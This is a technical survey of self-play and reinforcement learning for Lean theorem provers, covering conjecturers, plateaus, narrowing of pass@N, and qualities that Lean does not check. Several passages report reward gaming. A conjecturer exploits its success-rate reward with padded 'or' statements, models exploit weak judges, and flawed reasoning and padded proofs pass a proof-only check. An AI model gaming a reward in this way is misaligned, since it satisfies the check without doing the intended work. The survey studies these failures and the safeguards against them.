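One example of the conjecturer's output in Dong and Ma's appendix looks complicated but contains very little mathematics. It assumes that a + b + c = 1 and combines two inequalities, one of which adds up 1/(a + b + c)², 1/(b + c + a)² and 1/(c + a + b)². Each of these three terms equals 1.

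Statements that join many claims with "or" are a particular problem. Proving any one claim proves the whole statement, so one easy claim among several hard ones is enough. A prover that often picks the wrong claim will fail most of the time and succeed occasionally, and the conjecturer's training favours statements with that success rate.

Dong and Ma added two safeguards. They divided the length of each statement's shortest proof by the length of the statement and discarded the 20% of statements with the lowest ratios, since a long statement with a short proof is probably padded. They also gave more weight to generated statements that resembled the unproved ones in the original collection. In early experiments without this weighting, the conjecturer wrote mostly algebra problems even when it started from number theory.

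Both safeguards are rules of thumb, so adding a conjecturer brings unverified judgement back into a loop whose proofs are all valid. The conjecturer can learn to exploit the success-rate test, much as models in informal training learned to exploit weak judges. The damage should be milder, though, because a pointless theorem with a valid proof wastes compute but doesn't teach the prover to reason incorrectly.

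### Self-guided self-play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play long enough to see progress slow. They took 3,323 formal statements from the Goedel-Prover pool, after removing the easiest and the false ones they could detect. They then used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B to try to solve as many as possible, with eight attempts per problem in each round.

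Among methods that use no generated problems, expert iteration did fairly well, but late in training the number of newly solved problems per round fell almost to zero. The best method was a close variant of expert iteration that trains on every valid proof of any problem solved in at most half the attempts. CISPO, a method similar to GRPO, did worst because its attempts became too alike.

Their own method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), shows the conjecturer an unsolved problem and asks for a simpler statement that would help to prove it. If the prover solves a fraction s of its attempts at this new statement, the conjecturer's reward is

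(1 − s) × G

The reward is zero if the prover never solves the statement, or if the prover's success rate on it is in the top 30% for that round. G comes from a third copy of the same language model, called the Guide. The Guide rates the statement's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, then adds as many as two points for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complicated, G is zero.

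Suppose the prover solves a statement in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance and full marks for the rest. The reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A statement with the same success rate whose conclusion joins several unrelated claims with "or" would get a reward of zero.

To test the Guide, the team ran the same system without it. The share of generated statements with an "or" in the conclusion rose from less than 10% to more than 80%, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those in the original problems. The prover solved many more of these statements than it did with the Guide, which gave it more training data, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

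With the Guide, the generated statements stayed about as short and simple as the originals. This is weak evidence of quality, because the Guide's instructions penalize long or complicated statements, and the team wrote those instructions after looking through generated problems for flaws. The number of original problems solved was also higher with the Guide throughout training. This is better evidence, because the conjecturer was not directly rewarded for it.

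The team also fitted curves to estimate where each run would level off, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. SGS's estimated ceiling was about 7% above that of the best method without generated problems. The Guide's effect on the final level is uncertain. Refitting the SGS curve to random halves of the data gave ceilings with a standard deviation of 1.1%, which doesn't include differences between training runs.

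Even with its degenerate problems, the run without the Guide comfortably beat the best method without generated problems. In another run, the conjecturer saw no unsolved problems and had no Guide. It wrote plenty of difficult statements, but the prover did no better than without them. Using a fixed conjecturer, as AlphaProof does when it generates variants of a hard problem, avoided the drift. However, the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem that the conjecturer could write, and the supply of useful ones shrank.

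The best method without generated problems left 1,346 problems unsolved after about 4 million attempts, and SGS solved nearly 10% of them within 8 million. This somewhat overstates SGS's advantage, because it had more attempts and a second run of the other method would probably have solved a few of the 1,346 by luck.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the original problems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did at pass@4. By then, the smaller model had attempted each problem about 1,600 times while training on its successes, whereas the larger model had four attempts at each.

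### Could self-play keep going forever?

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which self-play would never run out of new theorems to prove. They treat theorems as points in an infinite graph and connect two theorems only if any prover of the type in question would have similar chances of proving them. Each round, a conjecturer moves from known theorems to randomly chosen neighbours. The prover can already prove most of these fairly often, so it can train on the proofs it finds and continue from there.

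The result requires the graph to be very well connected. Take any finite set of theorems, and divide the number of connections leading out of the set by the total number of neighbours its members have, added up one member at a time. This ratio must never fall below some fixed positive number, 1/κ. Suppose also that each round of training leaves the prover unreliable on at most a fraction ε of that round's theorems, where ε is less than 1/(2κ²). Then, with high probability, the number of theorems it can prove after t rounds grows at least in proportion to

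((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

For example, κ is 2 in an infinite tree where every theorem has four neighbours. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed growth is about 18% per round.

An infinite square grid also gives each theorem four neighbours, but it fails the condition. Counting four connections per theorem, a block of 100 × 100 theorems has 40,000 connections, of which only 400, or 1%, lead out of the block. The share is lower for larger blocks. Starting from one theorem, t rounds of moves between neighbours can reach only about 2t² others, so the percentage growth per round falls.

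Nobody knows which of these is more like mathematics. Chen and Li are most concerned about clusters with few links between them. If a theorem has 999 neighbours in its own cluster and three in other clusters, a random step leaves the cluster only 0.3% of the time. They propose a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the graph. In this example, it would leave the cluster about 75% of the time. They prove this advantage only for highly regular graphs.

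The other assumptions could fail too. A hard theorem might have no chain of slightly easier ones leading up to it, or a model of fixed size might not be able to learn every new batch. Even if all the assumptions hold, the result concerns only the number of theorems, not their value. Chen and Li point out that a prover's new theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. The number of theorems could therefore grow exponentially even with the drift that Bailey and colleagues observed.

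### A ceiling or slow progress?

A curve that flattens from round to round may be approaching a limit, or it may still be rising slowly. Suppose a tenth of the problems have a success rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per attempt, another tenth between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on. The prover then solves roughly another tenth of the problems with each tenfold increase in attempts. If it makes the same number of attempts every round, it gains as much between rounds 1 and 10 as between rounds 10 and 100. On a graph of scores by round, this looks like a plateau, although the prover would eventually solve every problem.

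Success rates can easily vary this much because long proofs require many correct choices. If each step has a one in ten chance of being right, each additional step multiplies the number of attempts needed to find a full proof by ten, on average.

Repeated sampling from a finished prover often shows this slow pattern. On miniF2F, the final STP model solved 61.2% of problems with 128 attempts per problem, 65.0% with 3,200 and 67.6% with 25,600, a steady gain of just under 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts. At this rate, solving the rest would take about 10¹⁶ attempts per problem, which is far too many to be practical. Later systems have solved nearly all of miniF2F, so the benchmark itself was not the obstacle.

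Other curves really do flatten. Wu and colleagues tested their prover on miniF2F with two ways of choosing which unfinished proof to work on next. Best-first search picks the one whose steps have the highest probability under the prover. The alternative uses a second model, called a critic, in half of the searches to estimate which unfinished proof is closest to completion.

| Searches per problem | Best-first only | Half with the critic |
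|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

Best-first search had almost stopped improving by 64 searches, but the same prover solved more problems when the critic guided the search. The limit came from the search method, which rarely found long proofs. During expert iteration, best-first search found proofs that averaged 1.66 lines, compared with 4.44 for critic-guided search.

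A training collection can also limit the score a system can reach, because some autoformalized statements are unprovable. Dong and Ma examined 20 LeanWorkbook statements that STP had failed to prove and judged that only 7 were provable. Their sample implies a maximum score of about 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.7% to 68.5%. STP's 28.5% and Wu and colleagues' 13.1% are both well below that range, so neither system had run out of provable statements.

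Bailey and colleagues' fitted ceilings need more caution. Their formula for the share of problems solved after C attempts is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, and C_mid and B set the position and steepness of the curve. Every curve of this form levels off at A, so a good fit doesn't show that a ceiling exists. Over the length of a single run, slow logarithmic growth could look much the same. In any case, SGS passed the estimated ceiling of the best method without generated problems in fewer than 80 rounds, so that method had not run out of provable problems either.

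## Does training on valid proofs narrow what a prover tries?

A prover can also stop improving because its attempts become too alike. If training concentrates them on a few kinds of proof, extra attempts mostly repeat each other, and theorems that need a different kind go unproved. Researchers first documented this narrowing thoroughly in informal mathematics, where false accepts could be the cause. But it also happens in reinforcement learning when Lean checks the proofs, so false accepts can't be the only cause. Expert iteration seems to narrow a prover less, though there is less evidence for that.

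### Starting models catch up in informal mathematics

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward for the final answer. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem (pass@128).

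Training can raise one score and lower the other because they depend on different problems. Suppose a model's attempts succeed 50% of the time on each problem in one half of a test set and 1% of the time on each problem in the other half, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 26% | 45% |
| Pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues saw this pattern develop during a single run, as pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

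The team raised the trained model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) until its output was as varied as the starting model's, but the trained model still fell behind at large N.

Lucky guesses might explain part of the result, since a starting model that tries many different things has more chances to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that each model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but each model had solved most of these problems by sound reasoning at least once. The result also appeared in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

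False accepts during training could still have an effect. A model rewarded for a flawed shortcut may use it more and more, and stop trying the methods needed for harder problems.

The result may also depend on the training method. *CoRPO*, a 2025 paper on a variant of GRPO, cites an experiment in which only penalizing wrong attempts improved scores at every N, while only reinforcing right ones made the model's attempts less varied. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions outscored the model it started from at every N.

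### The same crossover in Lean

He et al. ran a similar test with Lean as the filter. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter prover that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on Lean proofs but not yet trained by reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO for one pass through 9,600 theorems, making 32 attempts at each. Pass@N rose for small N and fell for large N, even though every proof that earned a reward was valid.

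In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same starting model and a similar set of theorems. The GRPO-trained prover was well ahead with one attempt, but the starting model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. Many theorems that the starting model had proved only some of the time became easy for the trained prover, but it failed to prove others within 256 attempts. On one theorem, the trained prover wrote the same proof 16 times out of 16.

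The losses were modest, however. All the methods in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* had pass@256 scores between roughly 82% and 88% on a test set of 200 theorems, so the best and worst differed by about a dozen theorems.

Training also helped at 32 attempts in He and colleagues' run. Their prover solved 7,860 of the 9,600 theorems over the course of training, and the starting model solved 7,707. The prover had not yet trained on any of these theorems when it attempted them, so the gain came from generalization. Kruszewski and colleagues trained for about three passes through the data, which may be why their starting model caught up so early.

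### Why pass@N depends on rare proofs

Suppose training raises p, a prover's chance of success per attempt on some theorem, by a small fraction ε. Its chance of solving the theorem in N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, then rises by about

ε · N · p · (1 − p)^(N − 1)

This gain is largest when p = 1/N. If p is much higher, the prover would almost certainly have found a proof anyway, and if p is much lower, it will probably still fail. The table gives the exact gain in percentage points when p rises by 20%. He and colleagues used 20% because GRPO stops raising a proof's probability once it has risen by about that much in one update.

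| Chance of success before training | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@32 | Gain in pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 512 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

To raise pass@512, training therefore has to improve the prover on theorems that it proves about once in 512 attempts. The prover rarely has a valid proof of such a theorem to train on, because 32 attempts produce one only about 6% of the time.

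For each of 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked the attempted proofs by their probability under the starting model, then checked which of the valid ones had become more likely by the end of GRPO training. Training usually raised the probability of valid proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the rarest ones.

They call this rank bias. GRPO's objective doesn't favour likely proofs, so they suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer, which turns rewards into changes to the model's parameters. The bias affected rare proofs that the prover had found and Lean had accepted, so it wasn't just a result of the prover seldom finding them.

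### Rewarding unlikely proofs

To counteract the bias, He and colleagues gave likely proofs a smaller reward. In a group of G attempts, a valid proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

where the most probable attempt has rank 0 and less probable ones have higher ranks. Invalid proofs still earn nothing. With 32 attempts, the reward for a valid proof ranges from 0.75 for the most probable attempt to almost 1 for the least probable.

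This small difference can cause training to make a valid proof less likely. If 30 of the 32 attempts are valid, the average reward is about 0.82. The most probable proof earns only 0.75, so GRPO lowers its probability. If only one or two attempts are valid, each earns well above the average, and GRPO makes it more likely.

A simpler change also helped: updating the model two or three times on each batch of attempts, where GRPO normally updates it once. The first update raises the probability of the likely proofs by as much as is allowed, so later updates mostly affect the rarer proofs. Each extra update added about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise took about 190, and training became unstable with four updates.

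| Training method | Theorems solved (of 9,600) |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 7,860 |
| Three updates per batch | 8,006 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The best version proved 358 more theorems than the starting model, more than twice default GRPO's gain, with the same filter and number of attempts. On held-out theorems, it did much better than the starting model at large N and slightly worse than default GRPO at pass@1 and pass@2. The variety of its proofs fell early in training and then recovered, whereas in the other runs it only fell.

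All the modified versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong as the default. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone stopped pass@N from falling at large N but barely raised it above the starting model's. Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty lowered pass@128 in informal mathematics. Their coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of the one that worked in Lean, so the penalty may have been too weak to help, but that doesn't explain why pass@128 fell.

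The benefit at large N is less certain than He and colleagues' results suggest. When Kruszewski and colleagues tested the reward for unlikely proofs, it improved pass@1 but left pass@256 close to the starting model's level.

### A trained prover that stayed ahead

DeepSeek had already trained the same starting model with GRPO to produce DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. He and colleagues compared the starting model and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL with their own prover, this time trained with the modified method on about 11,000 harder theorems.

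| Test set and attempts | Starting model | DeepSeek's trained prover | He and colleagues' prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out theorems, 32 | 78.3% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Held-out theorems, 128 | 83.1% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| miniF2F, 32 | 47.1% | 49.2% | 48.8% |
| miniF2F, 128 | 49.2% | 51.2% | 50.6% |

DeepSeek's GRPO-trained prover was still ahead of its starting model at 128 attempts on both test sets, so GRPO doesn't always narrow a prover enough for the starting model to catch up by then.

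DeepSeek may have trained on some of the held-out theorems, which He and colleagues excluded only from their own training, so these theorems are weaker evidence than they appear. DeepSeek's lead on this set also shrank from 6.5 points to 4.4 as the number of attempts rose, while its lead on miniF2F barely changed, from 2.1 points to 2.0. The starting model might still catch up with thousands of attempts.

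### A reported plateau at 42 theorems

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, reports much more severe narrowing in DeepSeek's trained prover. The prover solved 38 of the 244 miniF2F theorems with 16 attempts each, 42 with 32 attempts and still 42 with 64. Burton then varied how the attempts began, using a list of 15 openings, such as particular tactics, and some short hints. This raised the totals to 55, 58 and 60. In the three repetitions at 16 attempts, the changes added 17, 9 and 11 theorems.

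There are several reasons to doubt Burton's conclusion that reinforcement learning both taught the prover to prove theorems and narrowed it to a few strategies.

Burton's scores are far too low. One prover solved 42 of 244 theorems (17%), but Lin and colleagues measured 50.0% for the same prover at 32 attempts, and He and colleagues measured 49.2%. Goedel-Prover scored 36.9% at 32 attempts in Burton's test, compared with the 57.6% that Lin and colleagues reported. The shortfall in both provers suggests a problem with the test. The prompt may have suited them badly, or the script that cleaned up and re-indented their proofs may have broken some valid ones, since indentation matters in Lean.

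The different openings may therefore have worked partly by getting around a fault in the test. Other provers routinely solved 15 of the 17 theorems in the net gain. The results were also very sensitive to the prompt, since adding meaningless comments cut the score from 38 theorems to 25.

The plateau is also weak evidence. In He and colleagues' tests, the prover gained 2 percentage points between 32 and 128 attempts, or two to three theorems per doubling. At that rate, one doubling in a single run could easily add none, and Burton acknowledges that the result needs replication. Lin and colleagues found that the same prover kept improving, reaching 58.5% with 25,600 attempts. In Burton's test, Goedel-Prover also solved no more theorems with 32 attempts than with 16, even though it had no reinforcement learning.

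The prover had nearly all of its ability before reinforcement learning began, since He and colleagues found that the supervised version already solved 47.1% of problems. Burton attributes the prover's abilities to reinforcement learning because the base model, which DeepSeek had not yet fine-tuned on proofs, solved nothing, but this comparison skips the supervised stage.

Burton also counted the first tactic in each attempt, which is a more direct measure of variety. For 49% of the theorems, every attempt started with the same tactic. However, attempts on a theorem stopped once one produced a valid proof, so about 98% of the attempts in this count were failures on theorems that the prover never solved. The count shows that the prover fails repetitively, but determining whether reinforcement learning caused this would require the same count for the supervised version.

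### Why imitation should narrow a prover less

Kruszewski and colleagues explain narrowing by comparing how different methods approach the same target. That target is the prover that a round of exact imitation would produce with a sound filter and unlimited samples. It writes only valid proofs and keeps their relative probabilities, so it loses no variety among them.

A real model can only approximate this target, and there are two common ways to measure how far it falls short. If p(y) is the target probability of proof y and π(y) is the model's, they are

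forward KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/π(y))

reverse KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y))

Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for leaving out valid proofs, and reverse KL heavily penalizes it for writing invalid ones. Suppose the target is 60% proofs by induction and 40% proofs by contradiction. A model that writes only the induction proofs, in the right proportions, has a reverse KL of log(1/0.6), or about 0.5, but its forward KL is infinite. A model that keeps the 60:40 split but makes 1% of its attempts invalid has a forward KL of about 0.01, but its reverse KL is infinite.

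Fine-tuning on valid proofs sampled from the starting model minimizes forward KL to the target, which is that model's distribution restricted to valid proofs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL to a softened version of the target, in which invalid proofs are unlikely but not impossible. A weaker penalty gives the reward more influence and does less to preserve variety. Many recent implementations omit the penalty.

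A model that matched the target exactly would score zero on both measures, so the choice between them matters only because real models and training don't achieve an exact match. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the model's limits or the path of training matters more.

They also built a method with an adjustable setting, α, that moves between reverse KL and forward KL. Near the reverse-KL end, it behaved much like GRPO. At α = 0.25, close to the forward-KL end, it had the best pass@256 of any method in their main comparison, and its pass@1 was still considerably better than the starting model's. Only three theorems became unsolvable within 256 attempts. Across versions of their method, provers that used a wider range of library facts tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

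This supports the idea that imitation preserves more variety, but it doesn't test expert iteration directly. The theory covers one round of training on the starting model's proofs. In later rounds, the proofs come from a retrained model, and rare proof styles can disappear by chance because each sample is limited.

### Does expert iteration narrow a prover in practice?

Direct comparisons generally favour expert iteration. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments, a close variant of expert iteration solved more theorems than CISPO, whose attempts became too similar. In *Echo Chamber*, expert iteration narrowed a model's outputs more slowly than PPO did, but its accuracy was somewhat lower.

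Training only on successes doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RAFT, a method that trains only on successful outputs much as expert iteration does, was competitive with GRPO and PPO.

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) report in *BFS-Prover* that expert iteration did not collapse the variety of their prover's tactics. The prover searches for a proof one tactic at a time, and they measured tactic length in tokens, the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes. Between an earlier and a later round, the share of very short tactics fell by about 2.3 percentage points, but the prover still used a wide range of lengths. Its average proof grew from 10.2 tactics to 16.7.

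Length is a poor measure of variety, because a prover could use tactics of every length and still rely on the same few ideas. Longer proofs could also reflect harder theorems, since the team removed solved theorems from the pool after each round. The miniF2F results are better evidence that the prover kept some variety. Before a final stage of training on failed tactics, its score rose from 64.6% with 64 searches per theorem to 70.4% with 2,048, so the extra searches were not just repeating the same proofs. But detecting a crossover would require a comparison with the starting model at many searches per theorem, which is missing here.

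The training method may have helped preserve variety. At the start of each round, the team ran a search that considered only the tactics the prover rated most probable. They removed any theorem this search proved and left its proof out of the training data. Like He and colleagues' reward for unlikely proofs, this keeps the most predictable proofs from dominating training. Even so, the team attributes plateaus to a loss of variety in its later paper on BFS-Prover-V2.

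In Burton's experiment, the varied openings that helped DeepSeek's prover made Goedel-Prover prove 10 fewer theorems on average over three repetitions. This would make sense if Goedel-Prover, which learned by expert iteration, already tried a wide range of openings. But as Burton notes, it was also the stronger of the two provers in this test and so had less to gain.

Expert iteration can make progress even if it narrows what a prover tries. For example, Polu and colleagues' prover eventually proved a few deep inequalities that its starting model never proved in repeated searches.

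Supervised fine-tuning, which expert iteration repeats every round, can still narrow what a prover tries. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* reports that pass@N fell during this kind of training because the model's attempts became less varied. Averaging the latest model's parameters with those of an early checkpoint, a copy saved before the model had narrowed much, restored much of the lost pass@N without new training data. The developers of Goedel-Prover-V2 also averaged checkpoints to counter the loss of variety late in training.

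## What happens to qualities the checker does not judge?

Lean checks only the final proof, which is often a small part of what a prover writes. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the largest version of their prover averages 762 tokens when prompted for a miniF2F proof alone and 6,752 when prompted to reason first. Reasoning first raised its score at 32 attempts from 73.8% to 82.4%.

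Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is short, clear or useful elsewhere, so expert iteration with a pass/fail filter doesn't directly select for these qualities.

### A thought before each tactic

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of writing in an early system, *Lean-STaR*, by training a prover to write a short thought in ordinary language before each tactic. Human Lean proofs rarely include such thoughts, so GPT-4 wrote the first set. It was given the current goal and the human's next tactic, and had to write reasoning that could lead to that tactic without mentioning it. This resembles STaR's rationalization, because GPT-4 was justifying a step already known to be right.

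After fine-tuning on these thoughts, the prover attempted theorems from Lean's library. The team kept up to three valid proofs of each theorem, with all their thoughts, and trained on them. To see how much the thoughts helped, they also ran expert iteration without them. These are the miniF2F scores with 32 attempts per problem:

| | Without thoughts | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 41.3% | 43.4% |
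| After one round | 43.0% | 45.4% |

The final difference is six problems out of 244, and most of it was there before expert iteration, which added about five solved problems with thoughts and four without. The training recipe also mattered, since the score was only 43.9% when the team trained on GPT-4's thoughts and the prover's own thoughts together instead of one after the other.

In an earlier experiment with a weaker base model, the prover with thoughts outperformed the one without by 0.8 percentage points with one attempt and by 5.8 with 64. Lin, Sun and colleagues believe that thoughts make a prover's attempts more varied, which would counteract narrowing. But the prover with thoughts had also gone through two rounds of expert iteration, and the other had not.

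### How a wrong thought gets into the training data

*Lean-STaR* reproduces a proof in which one thought contains a calculation error. The proof is still valid because the tactic `nlinarith` does the calculation itself. Lin, Sun and colleagues present this as a benefit of combining a language model with Lean, and it is one for proving theorems. But in training, a filter that checks only the proof would keep the wrong thought along with it.

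The thought in another of their examples has faulty logic. The theorem is that for every positive whole number n, there are a larger number m and some p such that mp ≤ m + p. The proof chooses m = n + 1 and p = 0, which makes the left side 0 and the right side n + 1. The reason given in the thought is that the left side is not negative, which doesn't show that it is at most n + 1. Lean accepted the proof because 0 ≤ n + 1 is true.

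Exact imitation raises the probability of every accepted attempt by the same factor. Lean is a sound filter for proofs, but it doesn't check the thought before the proof, so it can accept attempts with flawed reasoning. A thought becomes more common only if it tends to lead to valid proofs. Suppose half of a prover's thoughts are flawed, and its proofs succeed 30% of the time after a sound thought and 20% after a flawed one. Flawed thoughts then make up 40% of the training data, and further rounds wouldn't reduce this share. A check of the final answer can accept a flawed derivation in the same way.

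How strongly Lean selects for good reasoning depends on how much of the proof automatic tactics can complete. There is no selection if a tactic can finish the proof regardless of the prover's reasoning, but a bad plan usually fails when the prover has to carry it out itself.

*FormalMATH* (2025), a benchmark of formal theorems, includes an example of a prover failing when given a bad plan. The task is to prove that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions. The prover received a written solution that looks for a contradiction in the remainders after division by 7, and the prover's proof failed. *FormalMATH* attributes the failure to missing detail, but the plan could not have worked, because x = −1 and y = 1 make the left side 0, which leaves the same remainder as 7. When the prover reasoned on its own, it used remainders after division by 13, which do give a contradiction, and Lean accepted the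 proof.

### Does the reasoning agree with the proof?

There is little direct evidence of how often a trained prover's reasoning is wrong when its proof is valid. Recent papers contain more evidence on whether the reasoning and the proof agree.

Ren and colleagues trained their prover to break a theorem into lemmas, then prove them. During reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward, its proofs often departed from the lemmas planned in its reasoning. The team therefore penalized proofs that left out any planned lemma during the early part of training. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but give no figures for the improvement or for how often the proofs had departed from the plan.

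A prover that departs from its plan may have found a better route. But the penalty extends Lean's check to part of the reasoning, because Lean has to verify any planned lemma that appears in the proof. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a similar rule in Kimina-Prover, which must reuse at least 60% of the Lean snippets from its reasoning in the final proof. Neither rule checks the sentences between the snippets.

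Checking those sentences is difficult. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it can't check whether a proof follows a particular line of reasoning. For proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, the paper sets out what a faithful formal proof requires. For example, the formal steps must follow the order of the written proof, and each step must come after the facts it cites. A script can check these conditions, but not whether each formal step means the same as the sentence it represents.

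*FaithSieve* (2026) faces the same difficulty in using Lean to help grade written proofs. It splits a proof into small steps and treats Lean's result as strong evidence only if the formal claim matches the right step. This could catch false accepts in a prover's reasoning, but the filter would then depend on unverified translation into Lean.

Some of the reasoning may be too vague to be wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that gaps were more common than logical errors in the proof strategies that language models wrote. It tested general models, but some of Lean-STaR's thoughts also have gaps. Before the last step of a proof that x = 13, the thought is little more than a plan to rearrange the equation and isolate x, and the `nlinarith` tactic then completes the proof.

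Good reasoning can still make a large difference on hard problems. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes nine competition problems that its system failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. When the team gave the system Gemini 3.1 Pro's written proof of each problem, it solved all nine in a similar number of runs.

*FormalMATH* found a much smaller effect. With 3,200 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 49.8% of a test set without reasoning, 51.2% with a written solution and 51.7% with its own reasoning. This older prover may have been worse at following a plan, and some of the written solutions may have been wrong, like the one for x³ + y⁴ = 7.

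### Length and padding

The average length of the proofs found for the training theorems fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0 during Polu and colleagues' run, even though the share of theorems proved rose from 67.8% to 76.0%.

Lean accepts correct proofs of any length, but the search prioritised goals that seemed close to a proof, and the team intended this to steer the prover towards shorter proofs. They also tested a search guided only by the estimated chance of success, but compared pass rates, not proof lengths, so it isn't certain why the proofs became shorter. A proof with fewer tactics isn't always simpler, because a powerful automatic tactic counts as one step however much work it does.

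Wu and colleagues found that some of their prover's valid proofs contained many irrelevant steps and took longer to check. They kept searching for other proofs of those theorems and trained on the shorter ones they found.

Reinforcement learning can leave much more padding. Seed-Prover's formal proof of the first problem from the 2025 IMO is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version, according to *ProofOptimizer*. *ProofOptimizer* attributes such proofs to a reward for correctness alone. That reward doesn't favour length in itself, but it doesn't discourage useless steps either, and it reinforces any clumsy step that slightly raises the chance of success.

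A formal proof also has to spell out details that an informal one can skip, so the extra length isn't all padding. The results in *ProofOptimizer* are a better guide to how much a prover could have left out. Its rewriting model shortened Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs by an average of 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench, and shortened four of Seed-Prover's IMO proofs by about half.

Lean can detect some of the padding in proofs. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) notes that Lean warns about unnecessary steps, but the warnings don't stop a proof from passing.

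Developers can also make length part of the filter, since a program can measure it exactly. In *ProofOptimizer*, three rounds of expert iteration on shorter rewrites raised the average reduction in proof length on miniF2F from 17.6% to 49.0% with one rewrite per proof. Reinforcement learning, which started after the second round and rewarded larger reductions, reached 63.6%. With the best of 32 rewrites, expert iteration did slightly better than reinforcement learning, at 72.3% to 70.9%. The paper attributes this to a loss of diversity during reinforcement learning, similar to the narrowing researchers have seen in provers.

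Selecting for shorter proofs can make other qualities worse. Some of the shortened proofs took much longer to check because they replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check of every case. Selecting rewrites for low checking effort instead eliminated this problem on miniF2F, but the proofs were slightly longer.

Padding may also make proofs less useful as training data. A model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the original proofs of the same theorems. The gain is small and the experiment preliminary, but the result suggests that expert iteration would benefit from discarding the clumsiest valid proofs.

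Reusable proofs also need a rule beyond Lean's check. *Seed-Prover* (2025) requires its model to write useful lemmas before the main proof. The system can then check and store each lemma separately and use it in later attempts. This system produced the 4,357-line proof, so reusable parts don't guarantee a concise proof.

### Reliance on automatic tactics

Automatic tactics let a prover finish a proof without working out the argument that a person would give. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) cites a study in which language models did much worse when researchers switched off common automatic tactics, even on theorems that people had proved without them. The models had apparently learned to depend on automation. The paper suggests that current datasets reward skill with a proof assistant's tools more than understanding of the mathematics.

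Heavy use of automation can also cause failures. *FormalMATH* examined 100 failed proofs from each of five provers and found misused automatic tactics in 43% to 78% of them. For DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the figure was 62% before reinforcement learning and 65% after. The share of its failed proofs with redundant hypotheses, which clutter a proof without making it invalid, rose from 18% to 34%.

These figures don't measure how common the same faults are in accepted proofs. The increase in redundant hypotheses is also hard to interpret, because the trained prover solves more theorems, so its failures probably come from harder ones.

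### Does formal training improve informal reasoning?

Proofs that leave the hard part to an automatic tactic contain little reasoning for a model to learn from. Training on them could still help with informal mathematics, because the same neural network does both formal and informal work. Learning which lemmas are useful in Lean, for example, might help a model plan a written proof.

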